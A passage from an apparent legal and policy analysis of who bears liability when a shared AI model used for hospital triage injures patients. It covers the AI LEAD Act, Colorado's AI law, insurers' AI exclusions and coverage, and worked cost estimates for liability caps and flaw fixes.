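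Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, quotes the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, calling the clause's final text "a significant improvement", while the Alliance for Digital Innovation said parts of it could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. The clause is less than two months old, so it is too early to know whether suppliers have left or whether anyone has received a useful warning.

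### Laws against waivers, and Colorado's disclosure rules

Congress could also restrict the contracts. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue the developers. As introduced, it would stop a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, but its supporters can reintroduce it.

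The bill might help the triage chain less than it first appears to. A court would have to decide whether a cap of one year's fees is unreasonable. The model provider's contract is also with the fine-tuner, which may count as a second developer rather than a deployer because it changes the model. In that case, the $24,000 cap could survive while the integrator's cap was struck down, leaving the integrator to bear more of the loss than before.

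Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about known limitations, training data and testing, and to warn them within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably caused discrimination. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law still requires developers to give deployers documentation about intended uses and known limitations, but it drops the broad duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The rules apply most naturally to the company that sells the decision-making tool, so they would probably help the hospital more than the integrator.

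### Can insurance replace a claim against the provider?

Insurance can pay the patient without anyone proving which company was at fault, but insurers have become wary of covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. An integrator can lack cover even without these exclusions, because policies for software errors often exclude bodily injury and general liability policies often exclude professional services.

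Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers claims arising when an AI product performs worse than expected. An insurer needs test results to price such a policy, so it may obtain information that the hospital could not.

A shared model makes this insurance risky. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 of the 2,000 hospitals for the $750,000 per case that a hospital can't recover from its integrator. With five cases a year across all 2,000 hospitals, the insurer expects to pay for 2.5 of them, which comes to $1.875 million a year, or $1,875 per insured hospital. If a bad update then injures one patient at each of 50 insured hospitals, the insurer owes $37.5 million, equal to 20 years of premiums at $1,875 per hospital.

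The same insurer would have good reason to get the flaw fixed. It could pay the provider the full $2 million and recover the money in about 13 months, without organising 1,000 hospitals. But it would need to know which hospitals shared the model, and rival insurers would benefit without paying.

Insurance otherwise puts little pressure on the model provider. An insurer that compensates the hospital can usually take over its legal claims, but it gets no better rights than the hospital had, so the same caps apply. Insurance can replace the money from an upstream claim, but it gives the provider a reason to fix the model only if premiums or the insurer's demands reach the provider.

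### Bargaining power, foresight and price

Small integrators need these terms most but can't force a large laboratory to accept them, so voluntary model contracts help only a little. The experience of banks and the health privacy rules suggests that requiring every hospital to obtain certain promises would work better, because a laboratory that refused would lose the whole market. Hospitals could achieve some of this without a new law by buying through a joint purchasing body.

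Model providers can name the version, announce changes, keep logs and pass on flaws they have already confirmed without predicting how a model will be used. Their objection that they can't foresee every use is therefore a weak argument against these duties, though it is a strong one against making them guarantee that a general model will triage patients safely.

Prices would probably rise. With a $500,000 cap in every contract, five cases a year would cost the provider about $2.4 million more than they do now, or $1,200 for each of the 2,000 hospitals. The hospitals would get that money back in compensation, and the provider could avoid most of the cost by making the fix, at a one-time cost of $1,000 per hospital. A provider serving only a few hospitals couldn't spread the cost as widely and might leave the medical market.

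Fixed costs are the more serious problem for small companies. If new terms cost every integrator $40,000 a year in legal work and testing, an integrator serving 50 hospitals pays $800 per hospital, while one serving two pays $20,000. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but then patients at the hospitals they serve would get less protection from the same flaw. Starting with duties whose cost falls mainly on the model provider would be better. A public list of confirmed flaws costs about the same to maintain for ten customers as for ten thousand, and an integrator with two employees can read it as soon as a hospital group with its own legal department can.
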